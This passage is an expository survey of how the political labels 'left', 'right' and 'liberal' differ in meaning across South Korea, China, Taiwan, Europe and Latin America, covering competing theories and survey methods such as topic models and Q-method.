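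Policy towards North Korea separates the camps more reliably than economics does. The progressive presidents Kim Dae-jung and Roh Moo-hyun pursued the "Sunshine Policy" of aid, trade and summits between 1998 and 2008, and Moon Jae-in returned to summits in 2018. Conservative presidents have preferred sanctions, deterrence and a closer alliance with the United States. Economic policy has been less consistent within each camp. Park Chung-hee, the military ruler whom many conservatives admire, ran the economy through five-year plans and directed credit to chosen firms. Roh, a progressive, negotiated a free-trade agreement with the United States.

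In South Korea, the word "liberal" is associated mostly with conservatives. *Jayu minjujuui*, which translates as "liberal democracy" or "free democracy", sounds anti-communist in Korean because it distinguishes the South's system from that of North Korea, which also calls its system democratic. In 2011 a conservative government replaced "democracy" with the phrase in the school history curriculum. Moon Jae-in's government removed "liberal" in 2018, and the next conservative government restored it in 2022. From 2017 to 2020, the main conservative party also used *jayu* in its name, the Liberty Korea Party. When the conservative president Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024, he said he was defending the free constitutional order against pro-North forces.

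English-language news agencies usually call the Democratic Party, the main party on South Korea's *jinbo* (progressive) side, "liberal". American readers will correctly infer that it opposes the conservatives, but they may also infer that it supports gay rights. Moon Jae-in, its presidential candidate in 2017, said in a televised debate that year that he opposed homosexuality. "Progressive" can also mislead. In February 2025 the party's leader, Lee Jae-myung, described it as centre-conservative and said that the progressive ground belonged to others. Much of the foreign press described his election as president that June as a liberal victory.

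A language model whose training texts about South Korea are mostly in English will have learned "liberal" as the name for Lee's side. In Korean texts, *jayu* appears more often in his opponents' speeches. Researchers who simulate Korean elections with language models have to choose between these vocabularies when they describe a voter.

### China: a left that defends the system

Chinese arguments about left and right go back to the May Fourth Movement of 1919, a wave of nationalist protest and cultural criticism. According to Chen and Beattie (2023) in *Right vs. Left*, the words no longer matched their original meanings after 1949 because politicians used them to attack rivals in power struggles. The Anti-Rightist Campaign of the late 1950s targeted people the party suspected of liberal sympathies. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping, who had led the turn to markets, told the party to beware of the right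 but guard mainly against the left.

In China today, the left defends socialist orthodoxy, state ownership and strong party rule, often together with traditional values, while the right favours markets, individual freedom and political reform. Both words mean roughly what they mean in Europe on economics, but closer to the reverse on social questions and authority. This can read oddly in English. Wolf's commentary for RAND, for example, describes Chinese opponents of market reform as staunch conservatives, "sometimes called leftists", and their adversaries as liberals.

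That is how intellectuals and officials use the terms. To find out what the public means by them, Chen and Beattie asked 509 urban residents of mainland China and two samples in Taiwan, of 106 and 311 people, an open-ended question: "What does 'Right' and 'Left' mean to you?" Two coders who did not know the purpose of the research sorted the answers. The table gives the results for the mainland and the larger Taiwanese sample.

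| Answer | Mainland China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| Vague idea | 37.3% | 52.0% |
| No interest in politics | 36.7% | 26.4% |
| Did not know | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| No valid answer | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| *Placed themselves in the centre* | *51.9%* | *63.7%* |

Most mainlanders who showed some understanding of the terms "left" and "right" linked the left with conservatism and tradition, and the right with reform and change. One said that rightists try to protect basic human rights while leftists are "usually conservative and advocate stability". In Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland, most of those who understood the words linked them the other way round, with liberty and reform on the left.

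It rests on a minority of each sample, though, and only 28 mainlanders gave a good explanation. The coding was also generous, since coders accepted answers such as "reform vs. conservatism", which don't make clear which word goes with which side.

The large number of respondents in the centre is also hard to interpret. About two thirds of the mainlanders who placed themselves there gave no acceptable explanation of the words. Chen and Beattie point out that East Asian respondents tend to choose the middle of any scale, and that people in mainland China have reason to be careful when a stranger asks about their politics. Some who chose the centre may be moderates, but an analyst cannot tell them apart from people who were cautious or did not understand the question.

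Wu's *Categorical Confusion* (2022) casts more doubt on whether the labels have any shared meaning for the Chinese public. In national face-to-face surveys from 1993 and 2002, Wu found that many people were willing to place themselves on a left-right scale, but that they understood the scale differently (differential item functioning) and their placements had no consistent relation to their policy views. According to Chen and Beattie's summary, this relation was weak at best even among people who knew a lot about politics. The surveys predate the online debates in which many younger Chinese people would have encountered the words, but newer data suggest the same conclusion.

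### Chinese policy views without the labels

Researchers can also ignore the labels and ask which opinions go together. Pan and Xu, in *China's Ideological Spectrum* (2018), used a website sometimes called the Chinese Political Compass, which students and researchers at Peking University set up in 2007. Between 2012 and 2014, 460,532 people responded to its 50 statements, such as "The modern Chinese society needs Confucianism", on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

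These visitors were mostly young men, and 21% were in Beijing. Pan and Xu therefore gave more weight to under-represented groups and drew a new sample of 10,000 that resembled the urban population in age, sex and province. This could not remove every bias, because people who seek out a political quiz probably differ from other city residents in other ways. Unlike official surveys, which need government approval, the website could include questions about multiparty elections.

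Pan and Xu first measured how well one underlying dimension predicts a person's answers. Guessing "agree" or "disagree" from only the average response to each statement is right 61% of the time. Knowing where each person stands on the strongest dimension raises that to 69%, and adding two more dimensions raises it to 73%. Comparable work on American voters reaches 79% with a single dimension, so Chinese opinions are organised, but more loosely than American ones.

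To find out how they are organised, Pan and Xu sorted the statements into seven topics and tested every way of combining the topics into broader dimensions. Seven things can be grouped in exactly 877 ways, from all together to all separate, so they fitted 877 models. The best valid one had three dimensions:

- **Political:** democratic institutions and individual freedom against authoritarian institutions and state intervention in private life.
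- **Economic and social:** markets and non-traditional values against state intervention and traditional values.
- **Nationalism:** territorial unity and suspicion of the West against less nationalist views.

People who wanted multiparty politics also tended to support private land ownership and sexual freedom, and to be less nationalistic. They were more likely to be well educated and well off, and to live in rich coastal areas such as Shanghai and Guangdong. A voter for Germany's FDP would find most of this combination familiar. An American Democrat would like the support for civil liberties and same-sex marriage but not the opposition to price controls, and an American Republican would probably have the opposite reaction. Economic and social views are therefore linked in China, but in the opposite way to the United States. According to earlier research that Chen and Beattie review, people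 outside the developed West who support a social safety net often hold conservative social values.

Commentators abroad quickly described the results in their own political terms. The Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, described an early version, based on 171,830 responses, as evidence of a divide between statists and classical liberals. But the camps do not correspond to supporters and opponents of the government. Pan and Xu note that people who want political reform also like the party's market reforms, while people who dislike the market reforms tend to support the party's rule.

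The direction of these correlations is more certain than their strength. In the main model, correlations between the three dimensions ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, which would make them almost interchangeable. Pan and Xu suspected that this was too high, and a simpler method gave 0.69 to 0.75. In *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism* (2025), they used 63 questions and new samples of 1,438 and 891 urban adults, and the correlation between political liberalism and support for markets fell to about 0.5. They think this is probably because the new samples were more diverse. Views on social equality and on ethnic minorities were only weakly related to the rest. Pan and Xu now conclude that a single left-right scale cannot summarise Chinese policy preferences.

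Pan and Xu (2025) also report in their supplement that where people placed themselves between left and right was almost unrelated to their policy views, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.08 across six policy areas. Of the 891 adults, 62% chose "centrist", 15% put themselves on the left, 6% put themselves on the right, and 17% could not place themselves.

About half of the respondents answered again a month later. Their policy views were fairly stable, with correlations between the two rounds of 0.71 to 0.78 in five of the six areas. The correlation for left-right self-placement was 0.09. A somewhat low correlation is expected when so many people choose the middle, but 0.09 is not much better than drawing a new answer at random. A company would learn very little about Chinese raters' politics by asking whether they were left or right, but it would get a usable measure from a dozen questions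 about policy.

### Psychological traits and the reversed labels

In Western countries, people on the right are on average less comfortable with ambiguity and more inclined to defend existing arrangements. Beattie, Chen and Bettache (2022), in *When Left Is Right and Right Is Left*, tested whether this holds in China. They studied the same 509 people whose explanations of left and right Chen and Beattie later analysed, but classified them by their opinions on political issues rather than by the label they chose.

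The pattern mostly reversed. People with "liberal Right" opinions in China were more tolerant of ambiguity, like the Western left. Those with "conservative Left" opinions scored higher on system justification, the tendency to see the existing order as fair and legitimate, which makes sense in a country whose order is officially socialist. The reversal was most reliable for traits concerned with knowledge and certainty. Results were mixed for traits concerned with threat and relations to other people. Economic and political opinions were more closely tied to personality than social and cultural ones.

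The reversal nearly disappears when people place themselves on the left-right scale instead of being classified by their opinions. Chen and Beattie found that, among the same people, those who placed themselves further left were slightly more authoritarian (a correlation of −0.12 with the left-to-right scale) and slightly more dogmatic (−0.09). Both correlations were statistically significant, but each accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The headline "left is right" therefore describes Chinese people with certain opinions much better than it describes those who call themselves left.

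### Taiwan: blue and green

Taiwan's parties grew out of a dispute about Taiwan's national identity. The Kuomintang (KMT) lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, retreated to the island and ruled it under martial law until 1987, while claiming to be the government of all China. It suppressed communists and other leftists, so no large socialist party developed. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) came out of the movement against KMT rule. That movement drew much of its support from people who thought of themselves as Taiwanese rather than Chinese.

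*Exploring ideological differences in Taiwanese perceptions of cross-strait relations* (Chen, Kironská and Čeněk, 2023) describes the KMT as pro-reunification and the DPP as pro-independence. These labels fairly describe the parties' origins, but in elections both usually promise to keep the status quo and disagree about how. They differ much less on economic policy. For example, Taiwan introduced national health insurance in 1995 under a KMT government, and the DPP has kept it.

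In Chen and Beattie's surveys, left-right self-placement was only weakly related to party leaning and views on independence. Respondents placed themselves on scales from deep blue (KMT) to deep green (DPP), from total unification to total independence, and from left to right. In the sample of 311, greener respondents were clearly more likely to favour independence (a correlation of 0.41, and 0.59 in the smaller sample). People on the left were only slightly more likely to favour independence (−0.18) or the DPP (−0.20), and in the smaller sample the link with party was not statistically significant. Position on independence therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in party leaning in the larger sample, and left-right self-placement for about 4%.

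Some Taiwanese people define left and right by party. About a tenth of the vaguer answers in the smaller survey explained the terms simply as the KMT and the DPP. Earlier research that Chen and Beattie review found that Taiwanese respondents understood the left-right scale more reliably when the question mentioned parties. In 2014, two Taiwanese political scientists, Hsiao and Cheng, proposed measuring the distance between the parties by their positions on unification and independence instead of left and right.

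Others hear "left" as a reference to the government in Beijing. One respondent in the larger survey wrote that the right meant democracy and the left meant communism. But the KMT, which fought the communists for decades and whose supporters lean right, is now the party that wants closer relations with the communist-ruled mainland. In South Korea, by contrast, progressives want closer relations with communist North Korea.

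## Theories of whether left and right have a common core

In 2006, a party that wanted higher pensions and more redistribution but opposed abortion and same-sex marriage would have resembled the left in the Czech Republic and the right in Hungary. *Separating Left from Right in Eastern Europe* (Lindqvist, 2020) compares the two countries using that year's Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which country specialists place parties on set scales. Czech left-wing parties were further left on the economy and more socially conservative than their rivals, while Hungarian left-wing parties were further right on the economy and more socially progressive than theirs.

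Both countries were under communist rule until 1989 and were democracies and members of the European Union by 2006, so one-party rule can't explain their different uses of "left", although it might explain the oddities of the Chinese "left". Some theorists hold that "left" still has one meaning in both places, and others that it has no fixed meaning at all. Karlsson and Lindqvist (2024) report in *Vänster-högerskalan* that there is no consensus, but they think the best-supported theory is that the two sides differ in how much inequality they accept. Lindqvist has defended that theory for years, so their assessment is not neutral.

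### Bobbio on equality

In *Left and Right*, the Italian philosopher Bobbio (1996) observes that people are equal in some respects and unequal in others. Everyone dies, for example, but no two people die in the same way. He argues that people on the left think what humans have in common matters more for a good society, while people on the right think the differences do. The left also tends to believe that most inequalities are products of society and can be removed, while the right is readier to accept them as natural or as settled custom. Bobbio's extreme cases are Rousseau, who thought people are born equal and society makes them unequal, and Nietzsche, who thought the reverse.

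Bobbio considers it meaningless to aim for everyone to be equal in everything, and he doesn't attribute that aim to the left. He judges which of two policies is more egalitarian by asking who shares in a benefit, what they share, and by what rule. Votes for all adults are more egalitarian than votes for men only, and distribution by need is more egalitarian than distribution by rank. The judgment always depends on the alternatives. His translator, Allan Cameron, gives the example of the Chartists, a British movement of the 1830s and 1840s that demanded the vote for all men. That demand was left-wing at the time but would be reactionary today because it leaves out women. Denmark's Venstre ended up on the right in a similar way.

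It is hard to decide which inequality to count. Critics asked Bobbio why the left, if it defends the weak, does not defend the foetus against the mother. He replied that the mother is weaker than the father. *The Inequalities That Divide* (Lindqvist 2022) finds this reply unsatisfactory because it does not follow from Bobbio's three questions about equality. An opponent of abortion could use the same questions, include the foetus among those who share, and be more egalitarian by that measure than a supporter of abortion rights.

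### Jost on change, Laponce on religion

The psychologist John Jost and colleagues added a second component in *Political Conservatism as Motivated Social Cognition* (2003). They reviewed studies with 88 samples from 12 countries and concluded that conservatism consists of resistance to change and acceptance of inequality. They argue that people with a strong need to avoid uncertainty and threat prefer the order they already know, and since that order contains inequalities, they tend to justify those too.

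Most of the samples were Western. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg and Eva Jonas objected in the same year that in some post-communist countries it was the left that resisted change. China's "conservative Left" is a similar case. Jost and colleagues replied in 2009 that resistance to change is "relatively content-free" and can therefore sometimes be found on the left. Lindqvist objects that a criterion that can fit either side does not separate left from right. The psychological claim may still be right, because anxious people may well defend whatever order they grew up with. But then we could no longer tell from a person's anxiety which side that person is on.

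The political scientist Jean Laponce called left and right a political "Esperanto" in *Left and Right* (1981), after the invented international language. According to Lindqvist, Laponce thought the words had two stable elements: the left is more egalitarian and secular, and the right is more hierarchical and religious. Otjes and Rekker (2021), in *Socialised to think in terms of left and right?*, extend the comparison, noting that people have to learn such a language. In European surveys from 2002 to 2014, only 2% of Norwegians but 31% of Lithuanians answered "don't know" when asked to place themselves on the left or right. Such answers were more common in countries with a recent authoritarian past or whose parties held similar positions. This is evidence that the terms are better understood in some countries than in others, but people who do know them could still agree on what they mean.

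Laponce's association of religion with the right is harder to defend. Muslim minorities in Western countries tend to be on the left, although they are often more religious than the majority. Lindqvist thinks this is because they are taking sides over immigration. To separate the religious explanation from the equality one, Lindqvist proposes the case of a country whose main conflict is between a religious minority and a secular majority. Laponce's religious criterion would put the minority on the right, while the equality criterion would put the majority there.

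### Sartori and the empty positions

The Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori wrote in 1976 that the labels "left" and "right" are easily "unloaded" and "reloaded" because they have no underlying meaning. On this view, the left is whatever stands opposite the right, and what it believes depends on the conflicts in each party system. Bobbio agrees that left and right are relative positions with no fixed content, but he denies that they can mean just anything, because the contrast between equality and inequality recurs in nearly every interpretation he examines.

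Sartori had described a more general mistake, "concept stretching", in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). A concept has a list of defining features, and covering more cases usually requires shortening that list. Researchers stretch a concept when they add cases but keep the list vague. Someone who learns in Sweden that "left" means redistribution, feminism and openness to immigrants, and then applies the word to Czech parties in 2006, is stretching it. Sartori's remedy was to drop features until only the shared ones remain. One can read Bobbio's criterion as an attempt to do this, with "more equality" as the only feature left. The definition then applies to more countries but conveys less, since a reader who sees the label "left" can no longer infer that a party supports gay rights.

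The political scientist Christopher Cochrane (2015) offers a compromise, comparing each side to a family. Relatives may share a nose or a way of walking, but no single trait is common to them all. Lindqvist answers that people join a side for many reasons, but that a single conflict could still have created the two sides.

For "liberal", a more useful idea is the essentially contested concept, which the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in 1956. Such a concept is a term of praise for something with several parts, such as art or democracy. People rank the parts differently, know that others do too, and all claim to be the true followers of the same original example. The long argument between free-market and social liberals fits this description well, since both trace their views to the opponents of absolute monarchy. If Gallie is right, no definition will end the argument, because each side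 has good reasons for its ranking.

The idea applies less well to raters than to historians. A Texan and a German who both tick "liberal" on a form may not disagree about what liberalism is. They may have learned different meanings of the word, as people do with "football", and a short definition on the form would prevent the confusion.

### Lindqvist's attempt to decide

Lindqvist keeps the equality criterion but argues that the relevant inequality varies. A society contains many inequalities, for example between classes, sexes, ethnic groups, religions and speakers of different languages, but usually only one or two dominate its politics. The left is the side less willing to accept the dominant inequality. His example is the Swedish People's Party, which represents Finland's Swedish-speaking minority. It was a conservative party until the 1920s, when language became a major source of conflict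 and Finnish nationalism gained ground in the centre and on the right. The party then found common cause with the Social Democrats. After the Second World War, class dominated politics again, and the party returned to the centre and centre-right.

Lindqvist pictures this as a map on which distances along an axis grow when people care more about it. A weighted average gives the same idea in a simpler form:

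overall position = w × economic position + (1 − w) × social position

Here w is the share of attention that goes to the economy. Suppose the redistributive, traditional party scores −3 on the economy, where minus means left, and +3 on social questions. If w is 0.8, its overall position is −1.8, which is clearly left. If w is 0.2, the same programme puts it at +1.8. Lindqvist explains the pair from 2006 this way. Czech politics was mostly about class and Hungarian politics was mostly about culture, so the same platform could be on the left in the Czech Republic and on the right in Hungary, even though "left" meant "less accepting of the main inequality" in both countries.

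An earlier study of European survey data by the psychologist Hulda Thorisdottir and colleagues (2007) found that views on equality correlated with left-right self-placement in Western Europe but not in Eastern Europe. It relied on a question about treating everyone equally and giving them equal opportunities. Lindqvist instead used answers from 27 countries in 2008 and 2016 to questions about four specific inequalities: between rich and poor, men and women, heterosexual and homosexual people, and the majority and immigrants or ethnic minorities. In every country, greater acceptance of at least one of these inequalities correlated with placing oneself further right, after controlling for income, education, religion and other characteristics.

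Requiring at least one of the four attitudes to correlate with self-placement is a lenient standard. If none of them were related to self-placement, and each had a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the right direction, about 10% of countries would pass by luck (1 − 0.975⁴, treating the four as independent), so luck cannot explain why every country passed. The more serious worry is circularity, since a researcher could look at which attitude happens to correlate in a country and then declare that the inequality it concerns is the important one there.

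Lindqvist partly answers this in his thesis by measuring importance separately. For the economy and immigration, he used the attention that party manifestos gave them over the previous ten years, and for homosexuality he used experts' ratings. He had no such measure for the inequality between men and women. For the other three issues, the link between attitude and self-placement was stronger in countries where the issue was more prominent. This is the best evidence for his theory, because the result could easily have been different.

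The two countries that prompted the research still don't fit the theory well. In the Czech Republic, people who were more tolerant of homosexuality placed themselves slightly further right, although the theory predicts no relation. Lindqvist also admits that it is unclear which inequality Hungarian politics is organised around. Specialists he cites describe the Hungarian right of those years as nationalist, pro-church, socially conservative and anti-communist, and anti-communism is not obviously an opinion about inequality. Views on change and on state intervention were also independently related to self-placement, so equality may be only one of several things that divide left and right.

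### The same party under each theory

The redistributive, traditional party is a hard case because most of the theories give two answers about it.

| Theory | Where the party belongs | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bobbio | Left on income, right on gender and sexuality, with no rule for combining them | A left that accepts more inequality than the right in every major dispute |
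| Jost and colleagues | Redistribution points left, tradition points right | A left that resists change more than the right does |
| Laponce | Equality points left, religion points right | A religious minority to the left of a secular majority |
| Sartori | The platform alone does not settle it | One criterion that separates left from right almost everywhere |
| Gallie, extended to "left" | Informed people go on disagreeing, each stressing a different part | Lasting agreement once everyone knows the platform |
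| Lindqvist | Left where class dominates, right where gender, sexuality or religion does | A country where the left accepts the dominant inequality more than the right does |

Only Sartori's view and Lindqvist's theory fit both the Czech and the Hungarian placement without adjustment. Sartori's view fits because it predicts nothing in advance, so it is a sensible default but a poor guide to a country that nobody has studied yet. Lindqvist's theory could guide research on such a country if someone identifies the dominant inequality before looking at which parties are on the left. A convincing test would give those two tasks to different people. Jost and colleagues' theory does worst by its own standards, because studies of some post-communist countries have already found what would count against it.

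### Offset and "liberal" under a shared core

Lindqvist argues that "left" everywhere means accepting less of the main inequality than other people in the same society do. On this definition, the midpoint differs between countries, and a person on the right may even want more equality than exists now. Suppose the parties in country A propose top tax rates between 30% and 50%, while those in country B propose rates between 45% and 65%. A voter who wants 48% is correctly described as left of centre in A, where the midpoint is 40%, and as right of centre in B, where it is 55%.

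The common core therefore explains why an offset occurs but does not remove it. The midpoint can also move over time within a country. In *From Dusk till Dawn*, Drochon builds on Bobbio to argue that political change first sets the centre against the extremes, and that left and right then re-form around a new centre.

Bobbio measures liberty on a separate axis from equality, so a "liberal" can be strongly egalitarian or hardly egalitarian. This second axis runs from liberty to authoritarianism and separates moderates from extremists on both the left and the right. Bobbio observes that since socialist parties appeared in Europe, people have counted liberals as right-wing in Italy and France and as centrist in England and Germany. He sets American liberals aside as a different case.

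The philosopher Elisabetta Galeotti proposed "hierarchy" instead of "inequality" as the opposite of equality. She wanted to avoid placing liberals too far to the right, because they accept inequalities that arise in a market but reject the idea that some people are naturally above others. Bobbio suspected that she favoured liberalism and wanted to protect it from a label she disliked. Even if the equality theory were proved, researchers would still have to ask German raters who ticked "liberal" for their views on taxes.

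## How people understand the words: open questions, vignettes and choice experiments

The simplest way to learn what "left" and "right" mean to people is to ask them, as Chen and Beattie did in China and Taiwan. Researchers also test the meaning indirectly by having people sort cards, rate invented politicians or choose between them. Most of this research concerns "left" and "right", so it is less informative about "liberal".

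### What Germans associate with "left" and "right"

In 2008, interviewers for the German General Social Survey asked 3,469 people to place themselves on a ten-point left-right scale. Immediately afterwards, they asked what people associated with "left" and "right" and recorded the exact answers. In *Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?*, Bauer, Barberá and colleagues found that 27% of respondents offered no association for "left" and 24% offered none for "right". About a fifth explained neither word. These people placed themselves at 5.6 on average, compared with 5.0 for the others, and their answers varied less. Some of them evidently picked a number near the middle without attaching much meaning to either word.

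Bauer and colleagues sorted the remaining answers with a topic model, a program that forms topics from words that tend to occur in the same answers. It treats each answer as a mixture of topics. The researchers choose the number of topics, and they settled on four for each word they had asked about. The table shows typical words from each topic and the average self-placement of the people whose answers fitted it best, with lower numbers further left.

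| Word | Topic | Typical words | Average self-placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Parties | SPD, Greens, PDS | 5.38 |
| Left | Ideologies | Communism, socialism | 5.36 |
| Left | Policies | Redistribution, people | 4.89 |
| Left | Values | Justice, equality, freedom | 4.06 |
| Right | Parties | CDU, CSU, NPD | 5.26 |
| Right | Ideologies | Conservative, National Socialism, order | 5.00 |
| Right | Extremists | Neo-Nazis, radicals | 4.90 |
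| Right | Xenophobia | Violence, nationalism, intolerance | 4.55 |

The parties people named for "right" ranged from the Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU), which have governed Germany for most of its post-war history, to the neo-Nazi NPD. People may be comfortable placing themselves on the right if they think of the CDU, but probably not if they think of the NPD.

People who associated "left" with values such as justice placed themselves about 1.3 points further left than people who thought of parties or communism. A gap remained when Bauer and colleagues compared people with the same party preference, education, income and other characteristics. One explanation is that the association affects the answer, because someone who associates "left" with communism will avoid that end of the scale. But the influence could also run the other way, since people who already feel left-wing have a reason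 to describe the left in flattering terms, especially if they have just told an interviewer that they belong to it. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose an experiment that would suggest an association to people before they place themselves, although it would also give some people a meaning they never had.

People's associations with "left" and "right" varied with education and region, but hardly with age, gender or income. Better-educated people were more likely to associate "left" with values and less likely to name a party. East Germans, who had lived under a communist government until 1989, were also more likely to associate "left" with values, and they more often linked "right" to xenophobia or extremists. West Germans more often thought of ideologies.

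These differences can distort research on other subjects. In the same data, each step up in education went with a self-placement 0.29 points further left. Once Bauer and colleagues took account of what people associated with "left", this fell to 0.20. Nearly a third of the apparent effect of education on ideology may come from differences in how people understand the word. The share could be smaller, because the associations partly reflect people's politics.

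### A word that German conservatives avoid

Some associations are mainly expressions of approval or dislike. Warode (2025), in *How do elites view ideology?*, measured this among candidates for the German parliament, who described left and right in their own words in 2013, 2017 and 2021. The three surveys yielded 2,335 usable respondents. Warode scored their answers with a list of positive and negative German words:

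sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / all words

A ten-word answer with two positive words and one negative word scores 0.1. Because a word list misses irony and context, Warode repeated the analysis with two language models that classify whole answers as positive or negative. The models' average scores for each party correlated with those from the word list, with coefficients between 0.68 and 0.94.

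Candidates on the left were more consistently positive about their own label than candidates on the right. In all three years, candidates of the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party were positive about "left" and negative about "right", using words such as "justice" for the left and "racism" for the right. Christian Democrat candidates were much less enthusiastic about "right" than these candidates were about "left", and in 2013 they were even mildly positive about "left". Candidates of the liberal FDP tended to be negative about both words. Only candidates of the far-right AfD became strongly positive about "right", from 2017 onwards.

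Warode expected the Nazi past and the rise of the AfD to make the word "right" unattractive to moderate conservatives. The data fit this explanation but cannot prove it, since they come from one country. An incident in German politics also fits it. When a public broadcaster described the CDU as a right-wing party, several CDU politicians objected to being grouped with the AfD, and some questioned whether their party, which calls itself "the centre", was on the right at all.

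A German conservative describing his politics on a form may therefore tick "centre" for the same reason that many Americans with liberal views ticked "moderate" in 2008. But we can't tell from sentiment scores which policies he has in mind. Someone who praises the right for "security" might mean more police or a larger army. Candidates also know more about politics than most voters, so voters' feelings about the words may be weaker or less consistent.

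### Different answers in different countries

Few surveys have asked people in several countries the same open question. In *Construct Equivalence, Probe Questions and Comparability of the Left-Right Scale*, Zuell and Scholz (2018) did so using a 2011 online survey in Canada, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Spain and the United States. They sorted the answers into categories, then compared which categories were most common in each country and how these related to where people placed themselves on the left-right scale. They concluded that people in different countries do not have the same ideas in mind, so comparisons of left-right averages may be wrong.

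A difference in lists of words cannot by itself support their conclusion. A Dane who answers "Social Democrats" and an American who answers "Democrats" may both be thinking of more generous welfare. Whether their answers count as the same depends on the coding scheme.

Some researchers avoid "left" and "right" by using two axes, one economic and one cultural or social, as the Political Compass Test does. In *The European Ideological Space in Voters' Own Words*, Gidron and Tichelbaecker examined whether "economic" and "cultural" are any clearer. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of ten Western countries in the summer of 2021. A random third of respondents described the economic issues on which their country's parties disagree, and another third described the cultural issues. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned each topic in six of the countries.

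| Country | Cultural question: immigration | Cultural question: traditional morality | Economic question: environment and energy | Economic question: labour market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 40% | 5% | 28% | 8% |
| Greece | 41% | 6% | 1% | 26% |
| Italy | 41% | 7% | 2% | 34% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 4% | 17% | 9% |
| Poland | 11% | 26% | 2% | 3% |
| United States | 15% | 10% | 3% | 13% |

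In Poland, "cultural" disputes were mostly about issues such as abortion and the church, while in Germany they were mostly about immigration. A Pole and a German who both call themselves "culturally conservative" may therefore be describing different opinions. The economic and cultural axes also overlap. More people mentioned the environment in answer to the economic question than to the cultural one, although political scientists usually treat it as a cultural issue. Immigration came up in about 12% of answers to the economic question, often because people were worried about the cost of welfare services.

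When Gidron and Tichelbaecker asked about culture, older people more often mentioned borders and asylum, while younger people more often mentioned sexism, homophobia and gay rights. The issues that voters mentioned were at best weakly related to the issues that an expert survey found parties in their country stressed, which suggests that voters weren't simply repeating what their parties talk about most.

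The differences between countries are more reliable than the percentages. The cultural question gave immigration, multiculturalism and national identity as examples, and the economic question gave taxes, inequality and the welfare state, so people were more likely to mention those topics. Everyone read the same examples, so these cannot easily explain why Poles and Germans answered differently. But answers averaged fewer than five words, and nearly half mentioned none of the topics that Gidron and Tichelbaecker counted. They also machine-translated every answer into English before analysing it, which may have removed some differences between near-synonyms in different languages.

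### The economic meaning of left and right in Latin America

Researchers can also infer what a label means from the opinions of the people who choose it. If "right" means free markets, people who favour free markets should place themselves further right. Zechmeister and Corral (2010), in *The Varying Economic Meaning of “Left” and “Right” in Latin America*, tested this with the 2008 AmericasBarometer, a survey of 37,035 people in 22 countries. The survey asked people to place themselves "according to the meaning that the terms 'left' and 'right' have for you". About 21% gave no position, and the share ranged from 8% in Uruguay to 41% in Belize.

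Zechmeister and Corral used two measures of economic opinion. The first combined three questions about whether the government should be responsible for people's well-being, create jobs and reduce inequality. The second asked whether free-trade agreements help the economy.

| Relation to placing oneself on the right | Less state involvement | Support for free trade |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 9 countries | 12 countries |
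| Reversed | 2 (Honduras, Mexico) | 2 (Guyana, Jamaica) |
| No clear relation | 11 countries | 6 countries |
| Not asked | None | 2 countries |

Both measures predicted self-placement as expected in only five countries: Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Paraguay and Uruguay. Neither did in Brazil, or in Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez had been president for nine years and called his programme socialist. Even in El Salvador, where the relation was strongest, the two measures together accounted for 11% of the variation in self-placement, compared with 19% in the United States.

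Some of the four reversals may be due to chance. Zechmeister and Corral used a lenient threshold, under which about two of their 42 tests would show a reversal by chance even if the labels had no economic meaning anywhere. Honduras is the most convincing case, because people who favoured markets leaned left both among those who knew least about politics and among those who knew most. This also fits the surveys of Honduran legislators, in which the conservatives were the ones who wanted more state ownership. In Mexico, the reversal appeared only among the least informed.

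Political knowledge made a large difference elsewhere as well. Among people who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions, opinions about the state's role predicted self-placement in the expected direction in five countries and in the opposite direction in another five. Among those who answered at least four correctly, these opinions predicted self-placement in the expected direction in eight or nine countries and in the opposite direction in one. In Uruguay, both relations were reversed in the low-knowledge group and as expected in the high-knowledge group. Pooling all Uruguayans who call themselves "left" would therefore combine two groups with different economic views.

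A weak relation does not prove a word is meaningless. Some Latin Americans may use "left" for a party, a politician or the poor, and others for policies the survey did not ask about. This kind of analysis can only detect meanings that the researchers thought to include.

### Q-method

Q-method, which the psychologist William Stephenson invented in the 1930s, shows how the different parts of a meaning fit together in one person's mind. Each participant arranges cards with words or statements on them on a grid, for example from "least like the left" to "most like the left". Each column has a fixed number of places, so nobody can put every card at the same end. The researcher then calculates how similar each person's arrangement is to everyone else's and looks for groups of people who sorted the cards in much the same way.

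Suppose three people sort five cards by how well they describe "the left". Each person must use every number from −2 to +2 once.

| Card | Ana | Bruno | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for the poor | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| State-owned companies | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Secular schools | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Honest government | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Disorder in the streets | −2 | −2 | +2 |

To get the correlation between Ana and Bruno, one multiplies their numbers for each card, adds up the results and divides by 10, the largest possible total. This gives 9/10, or 0.9, so they understand "left" in nearly the same way. The correlation between Ana and Carla is −0.4. For Carla, "left" is mostly a term of abuse. An ordinary survey would show that Carla dislikes the left, but not that she leaves help for the poor out of her idea of it.

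Q-method groups people who sort a set of cards in similar ways, whereas an ordinary statistical analysis of a survey groups questions that people answer in similar ways. This makes Q-method good at finding the different meanings people give a word, and a few dozen participants may be enough. It is a poor way to measure how common each meaning is, because samples this small rarely represent a country. The researcher also chooses the cards, so the study cannot find a meaning that is not on any of them.

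Elizabeth Zechmeister used Q-method to compare the meanings of ideological labels in Mexico and Argentina. Summarizing this research later, Zechmeister and Corral report that the meanings vary between individuals as well as between countries, and that they depend on how politicians talk. The public tends to connect the labels with policies where politicians do. Costa Rica may be an example. In 2008, a few months after a referendum on a free-trade agreement with the United States, opinions on free trade predicted self-placement there, but opinions on the state's role did not. Some people, however, may understand one label only as a compliment and the other only as an insult.

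### Anchoring vignettes, step by step

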